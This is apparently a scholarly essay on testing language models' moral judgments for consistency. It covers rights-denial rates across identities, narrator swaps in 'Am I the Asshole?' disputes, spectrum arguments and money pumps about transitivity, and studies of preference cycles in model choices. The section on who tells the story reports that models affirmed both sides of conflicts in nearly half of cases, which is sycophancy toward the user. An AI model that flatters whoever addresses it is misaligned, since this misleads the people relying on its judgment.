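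Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested many more kinds of identity. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". They asked four open-weight models whether each statement was true and counted every denial as an error. The error rate was 11.97% before chatbot training and 9.85% afterwards. An algorithm that searches for a coherent set of answers reduced the rate to 4.1%.

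These percentages measure how often a model denies rights, not how unequally it treats people. If a model denied the same five rights to all 213 identities, its error rate would be 13.2% even though it treated everyone alike. The error rate would be only 0.5% if the model instead denied all 38 rights to one identity and granted them to everyone else, which is about as partial as a model can be. The fall from 11.97% to 4.1% could therefore have happened without any change in partiality.

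A better measure from the same data would compare identities one right at a time. If a model grants a right to 90% of the identities, two identities chosen at random get different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If it denies the right to everyone, they never do. Alizadeh and colleagues do report that error rates varied between categories such as religion, race and disability, which is evidence of unequal treatment because every identity was paired with the same 38 rights.

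Some of the answers counted as errors may also describe the world correctly. Nearly a third of the statements concern countries, and a model that denies that people in a certain country have the right to a fair trial may be describing its courts accurately. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell considerably in all the models, as one would expect if some of the denials had been about law rather than morality. The "should" version is the better test of a moral judgment. Like the exchange rates, these results are about the models' answers, and the study doesn't measure a goodness direction.

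### Who tells the story

In Mackie's first stage, "I" works like a name, so "I kept the money I owed Eva" and "Ana kept the money she owed Eva" should get the same verdict if Ana is the speaker and the facts are the same. Chatbots could fail this test because the storyteller is usually also the user they are supposed to please.

In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues gave models opposing sides of disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that the models affirmed both sides' conflicting perspectives in nearly half of the cases. A model can consistently reassure both parties if neither did anything wrong, but that is unlikely to be true of so many disputes. Siding with whoever tells the story is clearly favouritism when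 the facts stay the same, but this condition is hard to meet because people on opposite sides tend to emphasise different facts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model rewrite each of 2,939 posts from early 2025 in several ways, keeping the narrator's side of the story but changing how it was told. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the 4 to 13% that changed when the models read the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

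The 24.3% is an average over two different rewrites, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the narrator. One rewrite turned the post into a third-person story about "the main person" and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person, removed only the forum's jargon and its usual closing question, and changed 21.3%. Since the narrator was the same in the second rewrite, most of the instability must have another source. The difference of 6 percentage points is a better, though still rough, estimate of the effect of replacing "I".

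The evaluation prompt may also have contributed, because the researchers adapted it to the format of each story and verdicts were very sensitive to it. On unaltered posts, moving the instructions into the system message, where developers normally put them, changed 22.5% of verdicts. A change in the facts is a less likely explanation, because two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

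The rewrites also moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming both or neither, without consistently favouring the narrator. Adding a sentence in which narrators defended themselves, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", made the models blame the narrator slightly more often. Such a sentence is some evidence about the narrator's character, so a judge who responds to it may be drawing an inference rather than favouring one person.

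Models don't always side with the person telling the story. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to assign blame in 131 disputes on which human raters had split evenly, using a scale from 1 (the author, who tells the story) to 5 (the others). Three of the four leaned towards blaming the author, though GPT-4o did so only slightly, averaging 2.86 against a human average of 3. The question referred to "the author" as a third party, which may have removed the incentive to please a user.

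Liu and colleagues also told the models to answer as people of different ages, countries and political views. French personas blamed the author less than Chinese ones did, and personas on the libertarian left blamed the author less than those on the authoritarian right. These differences are consistent with universalizability, which requires each judge to be consistent but lets different judges disagree. A swap test has to change who is being judged instead of who is judging.

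All of these experiments on narrators record the models' answers. Scoring the first-person and third-person versions of each story with a goodness direction would remove the effect of the prompt's instructions, because the model would only have to read the story.

### Strangers, families and a direction for the difference

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, examined a model's internals, but did not look for a goodness direction. They used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to free its hostages. In 178 of them, they replaced the people at risk with someone close to the person making the choice, so that "hostages" might become "your family". They asked 22 models what they would do, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions.

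Most models became more likely to break the rule when their supposed family was at risk. This change and two others, which stressed either the consequences or the victims' suffering, mostly shifted the models' answers by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family change had the largest effect of the three, at 12 points. But the dilemmas where the change affected the models most didn't closely match those where it affected people most. Among the six models the paper singles out as best aligned with people, the correlation between the models' shifts and people's ranged from 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-70B.

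These shifts don't violate universalizability, because they could follow from the principle that anyone may go further to save their own family than to save strangers. Godwin would call that principle mistaken, but his objection would be moral rather than formal.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Sauter and Schirmer found a direction for the change, s. They used a difference of means that gave more weight to dilemmas where the change had affected the model's choice more. On 32 dilemmas that they hadn't used to find s, adding s to the activations made the model respond more strongly to the change, and subtracting it weakened the response and eventually reversed it. Changing the activations this way lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points.

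A tester could use s to examine a candidate goodness direction w. Because s is a weighted average of differences h(family version) − h(stranger version), the product w·s is the weighted average change in the goodness score when family members replace strangers. Both directions would have to come from the same model and layer, and the tester would have to score the same prompts that Sauter and Schirmer used. If w·s is far from zero, w responds to closeness, which the thesis permits. To find out whether the score also depends on which individual is choosing, the tester would need names in the dilemmas and a separate s for each person. The direction would fail if replacing strangers with family changed the score by a different amount when Ana was choosing than when Eva was.

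## Whether "better than" must be transitive

Supervenience and universalizability have critics, but few of them would say that Ana's default gets worse when someone rewords it or swaps the names. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin challenge transitivity more directly, with series of cases in which each case seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. If those judgments are correct, a model that made them would fail a transitivity check.

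### The grammar of "better"

John Broome argues that comparatives, the forms made with "-er" or "more", are transitive as a matter of logic. If Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Ana is taller than Carla. On his view, "better than" is also transitive because "better" is the comparative of "good".

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) supports the transitivity of "better than" with evidence from usage. Someone who says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but denies that the soup is better than the dessert, sounds self-contradictory. The pattern extends beyond food and goodness. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred, we can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what the made-up word means.

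Some uses of comparatives seem to violate transitivity. Someone could say that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul more westerly than Tokyo, because in each case the shorter route from the second city to the first goes west. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is a special use, which doesn't combine the ordinary meanings of "more" and "westerly".

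According to Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Temkin makes a similar argument for the opposite view. He grants that "better than" is transitive in one sense, as a matter of logic or language, but thinks that in another sense it refers to an important moral relation that need not be transitive. Facts about English can't rule out such a relation, but given those facts, Temkin has to explain which relation he means.

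John Rawls gave a reason for transitivity that doesn't depend on grammar. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he required any conception of right to put conflicting claims in order, and he thought the order should in general be transitive. People need moral principles to settle disputes. If one claim outranks a second, the second outranks a third, and the third outranks the first, then whichever claim wins, another has a better case. This shows that cycles would make morality less useful, but not that there are none.

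### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends a more practical argument, which began with a story from 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because $500 doesn't make up for a lower rank. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 does. She starts with A. The dean offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, charging $20 each time. She accepts every offer and ends up with the contract she started with, $60 poorer.

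A professor who knew which trades were coming would stop after the first one, so Gustafsson uses a version that also works on people who plan ahead. The dean announces up to three offers in advance. The professor can pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no cost and end the meeting. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for C at no cost or keep A.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

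The argument that her preferences are irrational relies on these premises:

- Whenever she prefers one thing to another, she would accept some cost, however small, to get it.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- She knows all the offers in advance and trusts herself to choose rationally later, as long as she has done so up to then.
- At each offer, only the results she can still reach matter.
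- If preferences lead someone to pay for what they knew they could keep for free, those preferences are irrational.

One way out is to resolve at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. But at the last offer she would have to turn down C in favour of A, although she prefers C and nothing else is at stake. The plan therefore requires giving up the premise that only the results she can still reach matter.

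Another way out is to treat "A minus $20, when I could have had A for free" as a different and worse result than plain "A minus $20". Gustafsson replies that if people could draw such distinctions without limit, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. He would allow a distinction only where it is rational to care about it. Testers face the same problem when deciding which descriptions to put in the same equivalence class.

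The money pump concerns preferences, so applying it to goodness requires the further premise that we should prefer what is better. Temkin can't consistently reject this premise, because on his account, as Nebel reports it, one thing is better than another if and only if we would have most reason to prefer it. A real cycle of betterness would then give us most reason to have preferences that anyone could exploit. Temkin could accept that result, so the argument shows that believing in cycles has an unwelcome consequence, but not that cycles are impossible.

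It also covers only cycles. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that transitivity can fail without a cycle, for example if A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C are equally good. Gustafsson also argues against these failures, but assumes that a rational person can rank any two options.

### Twenty-six pains

Philosophers call Rachels and Temkin's examples *spectrum arguments*. Nebel presents one by Rachels in which A is a year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly less intense pain, C is four years of pain slightly less intense than B, and so on through the alphabet. Z is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) years of something like the discomfort of a hangnail. The lives containing these pains are equally long and otherwise neutral.

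Suppose A is a year of torture, and each experience from B to Z hurts slightly less than the one before it but lasts twice as long. B seems worse than A, C seems worse than B, and so on down to Z, which is only as painful as a hangnail. If "worse than" is transitive, Z must be worse than A. But to many people, a hangnail seems better than a year of torture, however long the hangnail lasts.

Temkin explains this by arguing that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration decides whether A or B is worse because they are almost equally intense, but it hardly counts between A and Z because their intensities are so far apart. This would be impossible if each case had a fixed amount of goodness that depended only on its own features, and if comparing two cases just meant comparing those amounts. Temkin's alternative, the *essentially comparative view*, is that for at least some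 outcomes, either there is no answer to how good the outcome is by itself, or the answer doesn't determine how it compares with others.

Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* that cycles can arise even if nothing changes from one comparison to the next, because goodness may have several dimensions that don't simply add up. Suppose three plans score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) for fairness, kindness and honesty, and that one plan is better than another if it scores higher on at least two of the three. The first plan beats the second on fairness and honesty, the second beats the third on fairness and kindness, and the third beats the first on kindness and honesty. The scores stay fixed throughout, so the cycle comes from the rule for combining them.

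### Which judgment to give up

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the general argument is a version of Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, as *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* recounts. If each drop in intensity is smaller than the last, the series may never reach a mild pain. Rachels's list avoids this problem because it reaches a mild pain in 25 steps.

To keep transitivity, one must therefore reject at least one of the 25 steps or the comparison between Z and A. Two simple formulas for badness illustrate this. Suppose A has an intensity of 100 and each later pain is 15% less intense than the one before (the numbers are invented). One formula multiplies intensity by years. The other multiplies intensity by years/(years + 10), so each extra year adds less than the one before.

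| Pain | Years | Intensity | Badness if every year counts fully | Badness if extra years count less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.1 |
| B | 2 | 85 | 170 | 14.2 |
| F | 32 | 44 | 1,420 | 33.8 |
| G | 64 | 38 | 2,414 | 32.6 |
| Z | 34 million | 1.7 | 58 million | 1.7 |

If every year counts fully, each of the 25 steps makes things worse, but the hangnail is more than half a million times as bad as the year of agony. If extra years count less, the hangnail is better than the agony, but G is also better than F, so someone in severe pain for 32 years would be better off with 64 years of only slightly milder pain.

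Michael Huemer accepts that the hangnail is worse and explains why it doesn't seem so. We often judge how bad something is by how strongly we recoil from it, but our feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers. A million years of pain and a billion years of pain feel about equally dreadful to think about, though the second lasts a thousand times as long. We should therefore distrust our reaction to durations like 34 million years.

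He also argues that a cycle leads to a contradiction. He compares suffering all of A, C, E and so on up to Y with suffering all of B, D, F and so on up to Z. If we pair A with B, C with D, and so on up to Y with Z, the pain from the second group is worse in every pair, so that group seems worse. If we instead pair B with C, D with E, and so on up to X with Y, and then Z with A, the pain from the first group is worse in every pair, provided the agony is worse than the hangnail. The first group then seems worse, but the two groups can't each be worse than the other. Temkin could reply that replacing every part with something worse need not make the whole worse, if the value of a part depends on what we compare it with. This reply is consistent with his view, but it gives up another principle that most people find obvious.

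Nebel's argument doesn't use transitivity. He adds the same three years of ecstasy to every case on Rachels's list and assumes that this exactly makes up for the year of agony in A, so that A is neither good nor bad. Anyone who thinks it takes more ecstasy can add more. D, with eight years of terrible pain, is surely bad. Anything worse than something bad must be bad, so E, which is worse than D, is bad, and so is every later case through Z. But if A is worse than Z, then A must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neither good nor bad. Someone who believes in the cycle has to say either that a thing can be worse than something bad without being bad, or that none of these lives is bad, even those with decades of agony.

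Temkin defends a similar gap between "hairy" and "hairier". Suppose we keep adding hairs to a head while spreading them slightly less evenly. Each change seems to make the head hairier, but the head ends up with a large bald spot, so it is no longer hairy. Nebel finds it hard to believe that the number of hairs could matter so much to whether one head is hairier than another and so little to whether a head is hairy.

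He tentatively suggests that spectrum arguments resemble the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. When several factors matter, a slight change in one never seems to outweigh a large change in another. For example, slightly higher blood sugar shouldn't make someone unhealthy if their blood pressure improves a lot. But after enough such exchanges, their blood sugar will be dangerously high. If this diagnosis is right, at least one of the 25 steps doesn't make things worse, even if nobody can say which.

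Defenders of transitivity have the better case, because accepting cycles means giving up several other principles that are at least as plausible as any judgment about hangnails. Their weakness is that they can't agree on which of the 26 judgments is false.

### Two careers and ten dollars

Transitivity is easy to confuse with *completeness*, which requires that for any two cases, one is better or they are equally good. A relation can be transitive without being complete, as "ancestor of" is. If Ana is an ancestor of Ben and Ben is an ancestor of Carla, then Ana is an ancestor of Carla, but neither of two sisters is an ancestor of the other.

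The main argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument. Dorr and colleagues discuss Ruth Chang's version, which is based on Joseph Raz's work. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. Raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars makes the music career slightly better, but still doesn't seem to make it better than the legal one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to the music career would have made it the better of the two. So the original music career was not better than, worse than or equally as good as the legal one.

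Raz concluded that such options are *incomparable*. Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls *on a par*. Two options on a par are similar in overall value, but each is better in different respects, so a choice between them can still rest on reasons, whereas we might as well flip a coin between equally good options.

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness with another argument from usage. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" seems to imply that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incomparable or on a par, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Yet the inference sounds valid for papers, dances, admiration and anything else we judge in several respects. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that the inference is valid, which requires completeness.

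A believer in parity could reply that we accept the inference because we don't have the hard cases in mind, but they must also say that neither career is as good as the other, which sounds odd even when we do have those cases in mind. Completeness is also compatible with our uncertainty. On some accounts of vagueness, it can be true that one of the careers is at least as good as the other, even if this isn't definitely true of either one.

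Some philosophers, including Chang, use parity to answer the spectrum arguments. If some pain on the list is only on a par with the one before it, there is no cycle. Nebel replies that anything bad is worse than anything comparable that isn't bad. Suppose D is bad and E is on a par with it. If E weren't bad, D would be worse than E rather than on a par with it. So E is bad too, and because the same reasoning applies to each later pain down to Z, the original problem remains.

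Incomplete rankings can produce cycles in forced choices. Suppose a model must pick one career from each pair and picks at random when neither is better. It might pick the original music career over law, law over the better-paid music career, and the better-paid music career over the original. These choices form a cycle, but only the last reflects a judgment that one option is better, and that judgment is correct. A fair test therefore has to let the model answer that neither is better.

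### One number per case

A goodness direction gives every case a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, and "greater than" is transitive. Reading a higher score as "better" therefore assumes that "better than" is complete and transitive before anyone has tested the direction.

If completeness fails, as in the careers example, scores cannot represent every comparison. Suppose the music career scores 7 and the better-paid version scores 7.1. The law career is neither better nor worse than either, so its score would have to equal both 7 and 7.1.

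We could instead say that one case is better than another only if its score is higher by more than some margin m. With a margin of 0.08, law could score 7.05, which is within the margin of both music careers, and the better-paid music career would still be better than the original. But suppose the clarinettist gets a second raise, which again makes the career better without making it better than law. Each raise must add more than m, so the scores of the three music careers must span more than 2m. But law must be within m of both the lowest and the highest, which limits the span to 2m, so no margin and set of scores can satisfy both conditions.

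Using several directions, perhaps one for creative fulfilment and one for financial security, solves this problem. If one career counts as better only when it scores at least as high on every direction and higher on at least one, the ranking is transitive but incomplete. A raise then always improves the music career without putting it above law. But this leaves two options unranked whenever the values conflict, even if one option is far better in one respect and barely worse in another.

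Failures of transitivity are harder to accommodate, because a margin and this way of combining directions both produce transitive rankings and so cannot represent a cycle. A tester could instead count one option as better than another when it is better on two of three dimensions, as in the example of the three plans, but then no single direction would represent goodness.

### Whether moral truths fit together

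Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, raises a more general doubt about using consistency to test moral judgments. He starts from an optimistic remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things are all connected and lies don't fit in with them. If so, a model could use what it knows to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data. This works well for geography. If a model believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris, at least one belief is false.

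Queloz argues that truths about values may not fit together like this. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and have no common measure. Honesty may require telling a friend a painful truth while kindness requires keeping quiet. In Queloz's view, we can notice this conflict and remain just as confident of both requirements. We have to decide which matters more in the situation, and we regret not meeting the other. If he is right, a method that removed the inconsistency would distort the moral facts.

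The best reply to Queloz accepts that such conflicts are real, though some moral theories deny it. Kantians argue that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so two duties that can't both be fulfilled were never both duties. Utilitarians measure everything by a single value. But honesty can count in favour of speaking and kindness against it without contradiction, just as a bridge can be both long and narrow. The three checks apply to verdicts on a case as a whole, and a pluralist can accept that two identical dilemmas must get the same verdict, whoever faces them. Queloz allows that values with no common measure can still be compared. Where they can't, the natural result is that some options are incomparable, which doesn't produce a cycle of better and worse.

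Queloz's argument adds a reason why passing the test may be weaker evidence of correct views in ethics than in forecasting. If moral truths are less connected to one another than facts about the world are, a model could be badly wrong about privacy without contradicting its correct views about promises, even if every rule in the test were sound.

### Testing while the dispute is open

Whether a cycle shows an error depends on whether "better than" is transitive. If Temkin is right that it isn't, no single direction can represent "better than" across all cases, because numerical scores can't form a cycle. A transitivity check on pairwise choices would also reject a judge who compared the 26 pains correctly. If the defenders of transitivity are right, a judge who says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A is wrong about at least one pair.

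The tester can avoid much of the dispute by choosing cases that differ in only one respect. For example, repaying Ben on Friday, a month late or a year late differ only in the length of the delay. Temkin's explanation requires different factors to matter in different comparisons, so it gives no reason to expect a cycle here, and both sides can count a cycle as a mistake. Cases that trade one value against another are more controversial, but they can still be informative. A direction's scores for Rachels's 26 pains must contradict at least one of the 26 judgments, and the tester can see which.

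## Transitivity in a direction's scores and in a model's choices

A pointwise score can't produce a cycle, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Even a random direction passes the transitivity check, so passing is no evidence that a direction measures goodness.

Probes trained on h(A) − h(B) have the same limit, because they only subtract one score from another. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of modelling preferences between two chatbot answers. The model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that someone prefers A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)). It can't represent people's preferences when they are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

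Transitivity can fail when a model or a probe reads both cases together. Let h(A, B) be the activations for a prompt that contains both A and B, and let a probe u count A as better when u·h(A, B) is positive. Then u·h(A, B), u·h(B, C) and u·h(C, A) can all be positive, which would be a cycle. Transitivity also matters when testing whether a direction's scores predict the model's pairwise choices. Separate scores for each case can't form a cycle, so they can't match all of the model's choices if those choices form one.

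### Comparing scores with choices

A simple measure of the match is

agreement = (pairs in which the model chooses the higher-scoring case) / (all pairs)

In the invented loan example, repaying on Friday scored 12, repaying a month late scored 6 and never repaying scored 3. Here are three sets of choices that a model might make between these cases:

| Pair | Higher score | Choices X | Choices Y | Choices Z |
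|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday or a month late | Friday | Friday | Friday | Friday |
| A month late or never | A month late | A month late | Never | A month late |
| Friday or never | Friday | Friday | Friday | Never |
| Agreement | | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Y and Z have the same agreement for different reasons. Y is transitive, with Friday first, never repaying second and repaying late last, so another direction could match all three choices. Z is a cycle, so no direction could match more than two. A tester should therefore compare a direction's agreement with the best that any ranking can achieve. For three cases, this means trying six rankings.

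A model's choices also vary from run to run. If it makes each choice in a three-case cycle 90% of the time, the best ranking matches 90% of its answers on two pairs and 10% on the third, or 63% overall. Even full agreement would show only that the direction orders cases as the model's choices do, not that it measures goodness.

### When two scores count as equal

Two scores are almost never exactly equal, so a tester may count cases as equally good if their scores differ by less than some tolerance. Suppose three cases score 0, 0.08 and 0.16, and the tolerance is 0.1. The first two count as equally good, and so do the last two. But the first and third differ by 0.16, so the third counts as better than the first. "Equally good" is therefore not transitive, even if the scores are perfect, although "better than" still is, because two gaps of more than 0.1 in the same direction add up to more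 than 0.2.

The same problem can affect a supervenience check. If each of ten successive rewordings raises the score by 0.08, every step is within the tolerance, but the last version scores 0.8 higher than the original. The tester should therefore compare every version with all the others, not just with the one before it.

Sorting scores into bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, restores transitivity but puts 0.099 and 0.101 in different bands. It is usually better to describe such pairs as "too close to call", a relation that need not be transitive.

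Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when made to choose between $3,000 and a car, picked whichever was listed as option A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They concluded that models express indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging over the two orders turns these choices into a 50–50 split, which made fitted utilities match many models' choices better.

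Showing each pair in only one order can mislead a tester. If the prompts list A before B, B before C and C before A, a model that always picks the first option produces a cycle. If the third prompt lists A before C instead, the same model appears to have a transitive ranking, and reversing the order within every pair reverses that ranking.

### How often models' choices form cycles

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, then sampled triples to check for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of triples in the largest models. If a coin toss decided each choice, a quarter of triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible results for three choices are cycles.

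To estimate utilities from these choices, they treated the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts its input into a probability that is above one half whenever μ(x) is greater than μ(y). The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a direction, because a direction can fully match a model's choices only if those choices follow a single ranking.

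However, cycles are unlikely because the list of outcomes runs from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Every option in a cycle must win one comparison, and the asteroid will almost never win any, so a triple that includes it will almost never form a cycle. A harder test would use cases where the options are about equally good or where one value conflicts with another.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two wrongs was morally worse. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and the seven kinds form 21 pairs. With six levels of severity, two orders of presentation and five models, they had 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the models, so the results contain no sampling noise.

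In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so in about one set in 400. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or whether there was one, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. At one level, it moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking, and most of the other wrongs changed places too. Position seems to have mattered more there than the wrongs themselves. None of the models had a chance to reason before answering.

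Older models did worse on a different test. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models 161 rounds of constrained choices about five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Seven models were more consistent with maximising a single utility function than 95% of simulated random choosers. About two would be expected to reach that threshold by chance. Even those seven contradicted themselves in places, so the result shows only that their answers weren't random.

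### One noisy ranking or several

A model with one ranking could still produce some cycles by chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether chance alone could explain the cycles in models' choices. They had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items.

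Their test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*. Let p(A, B) be the probability that a model chooses A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, then p(A, C) must be at least as large as the larger of the two. For example, a model that chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time to pass. The idea is that A is further above C than above B, so noise should reverse the choice of A over C less often.

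GPT-OSS 20B violated this rule in the car dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. In the car dilemmas, the average shortfall in p(A, C) was about 3 to 9 percentage points larger than the researchers expected from noise, depending on the model.

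This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' utility model. A single ranking guarantees strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is independent and equally large for every item, and their model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.3 for A and B and 3 for C. The model then chooses A over B 99% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 75% of the time, which is a large violation from a single ranking. The athlete example is harder to explain this way, because unequal noise can't make the majority choices form a cycle.

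Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of them transitive. Suppose that a model follows each of these invented rankings of whom to sacrifice a third of the time:

| Ranking | Sacrifice first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Athlete | Executive | Old woman |
| 2 | Executive | Old woman | Athlete |
| 3 | Old woman | Athlete | Executive |

The athlete comes before the executive in rankings 1 and 3, the executive before the old woman in 1 and 2, and the old woman before the athlete in 2 and 3. The model therefore makes each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time, although no single ranking contains a cycle. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with the model's rankings in place of the voters'.

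Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of up to five sets of scores or, with some probability, from a coin toss. In most cases, it predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains for half-lives and the car dilemmas. The effective number of rankings in the car dilemmas ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected people such as doctors and executives.

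These rankings need not be competing moral outlooks, because fitting some models' choices about city populations also took several rankings, and only one ranking of populations is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver forty-first and two others put it third, when it is actually nineteenth. A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas took only one ranking to fit, but they failed the test for a single ranking with equal noise. Something else, perhaps unequal noise, must have caused those violations.

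Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture idea more directly. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of rankings

p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2

If a model makes each of the three choices in a cycle 60% of the time, the probabilities add up to 1.8, which a mixture of rankings could produce. At 90% they add up to 2.7, which is above the limit of 2 for any such mixture. Only 13 of the 60 sets satisfied this limit and the additional limits for seven items, while the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets.

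That is evidence against the mixture explanation, but the test is very strict. If a model gives 100% probability to A being worse than B and to B being worse than C, but only 95% to A being worse than C, the total is 2.05 and the model fails. Six of GPT-5.2's 12 sets followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, but only five of its sets passed the mixture test, so at least one set failed despite following a ranking that closely. The size of the violations would be more informative than the number of failures.

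### Improving one thing at a time

If a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, then transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that get steadily better in one respect. The original outcomes came from Mazeika and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other versions, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps.

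The researchers had each model compare every step with 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. Against any given statement, each step should win at least as often as the step below it. A sequence of 2, 5, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 wins out of 20 passes, but changing the 15 to 11 makes it fail because 11 is lower than the 12 before it. *Strict monotonicity* is the share of the 3,000 sequences that never fall.

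| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time, so confusion about which step is better can't explain the failures. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized model, contrary to the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

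Strict monotonicity is both too harsh and too lenient. It counts a drop from 15 wins to 14 as a failure, although the model still prefers both steps to the outside statement, so many failures aren't cycles. It also passes a model that rejects all seven steps every time, because a flat sequence never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 probably benefited from this, since its win rates were notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its sequences passed but only 58% had a statistically detectable trend, so at least a fifth of its sequences passed without one.

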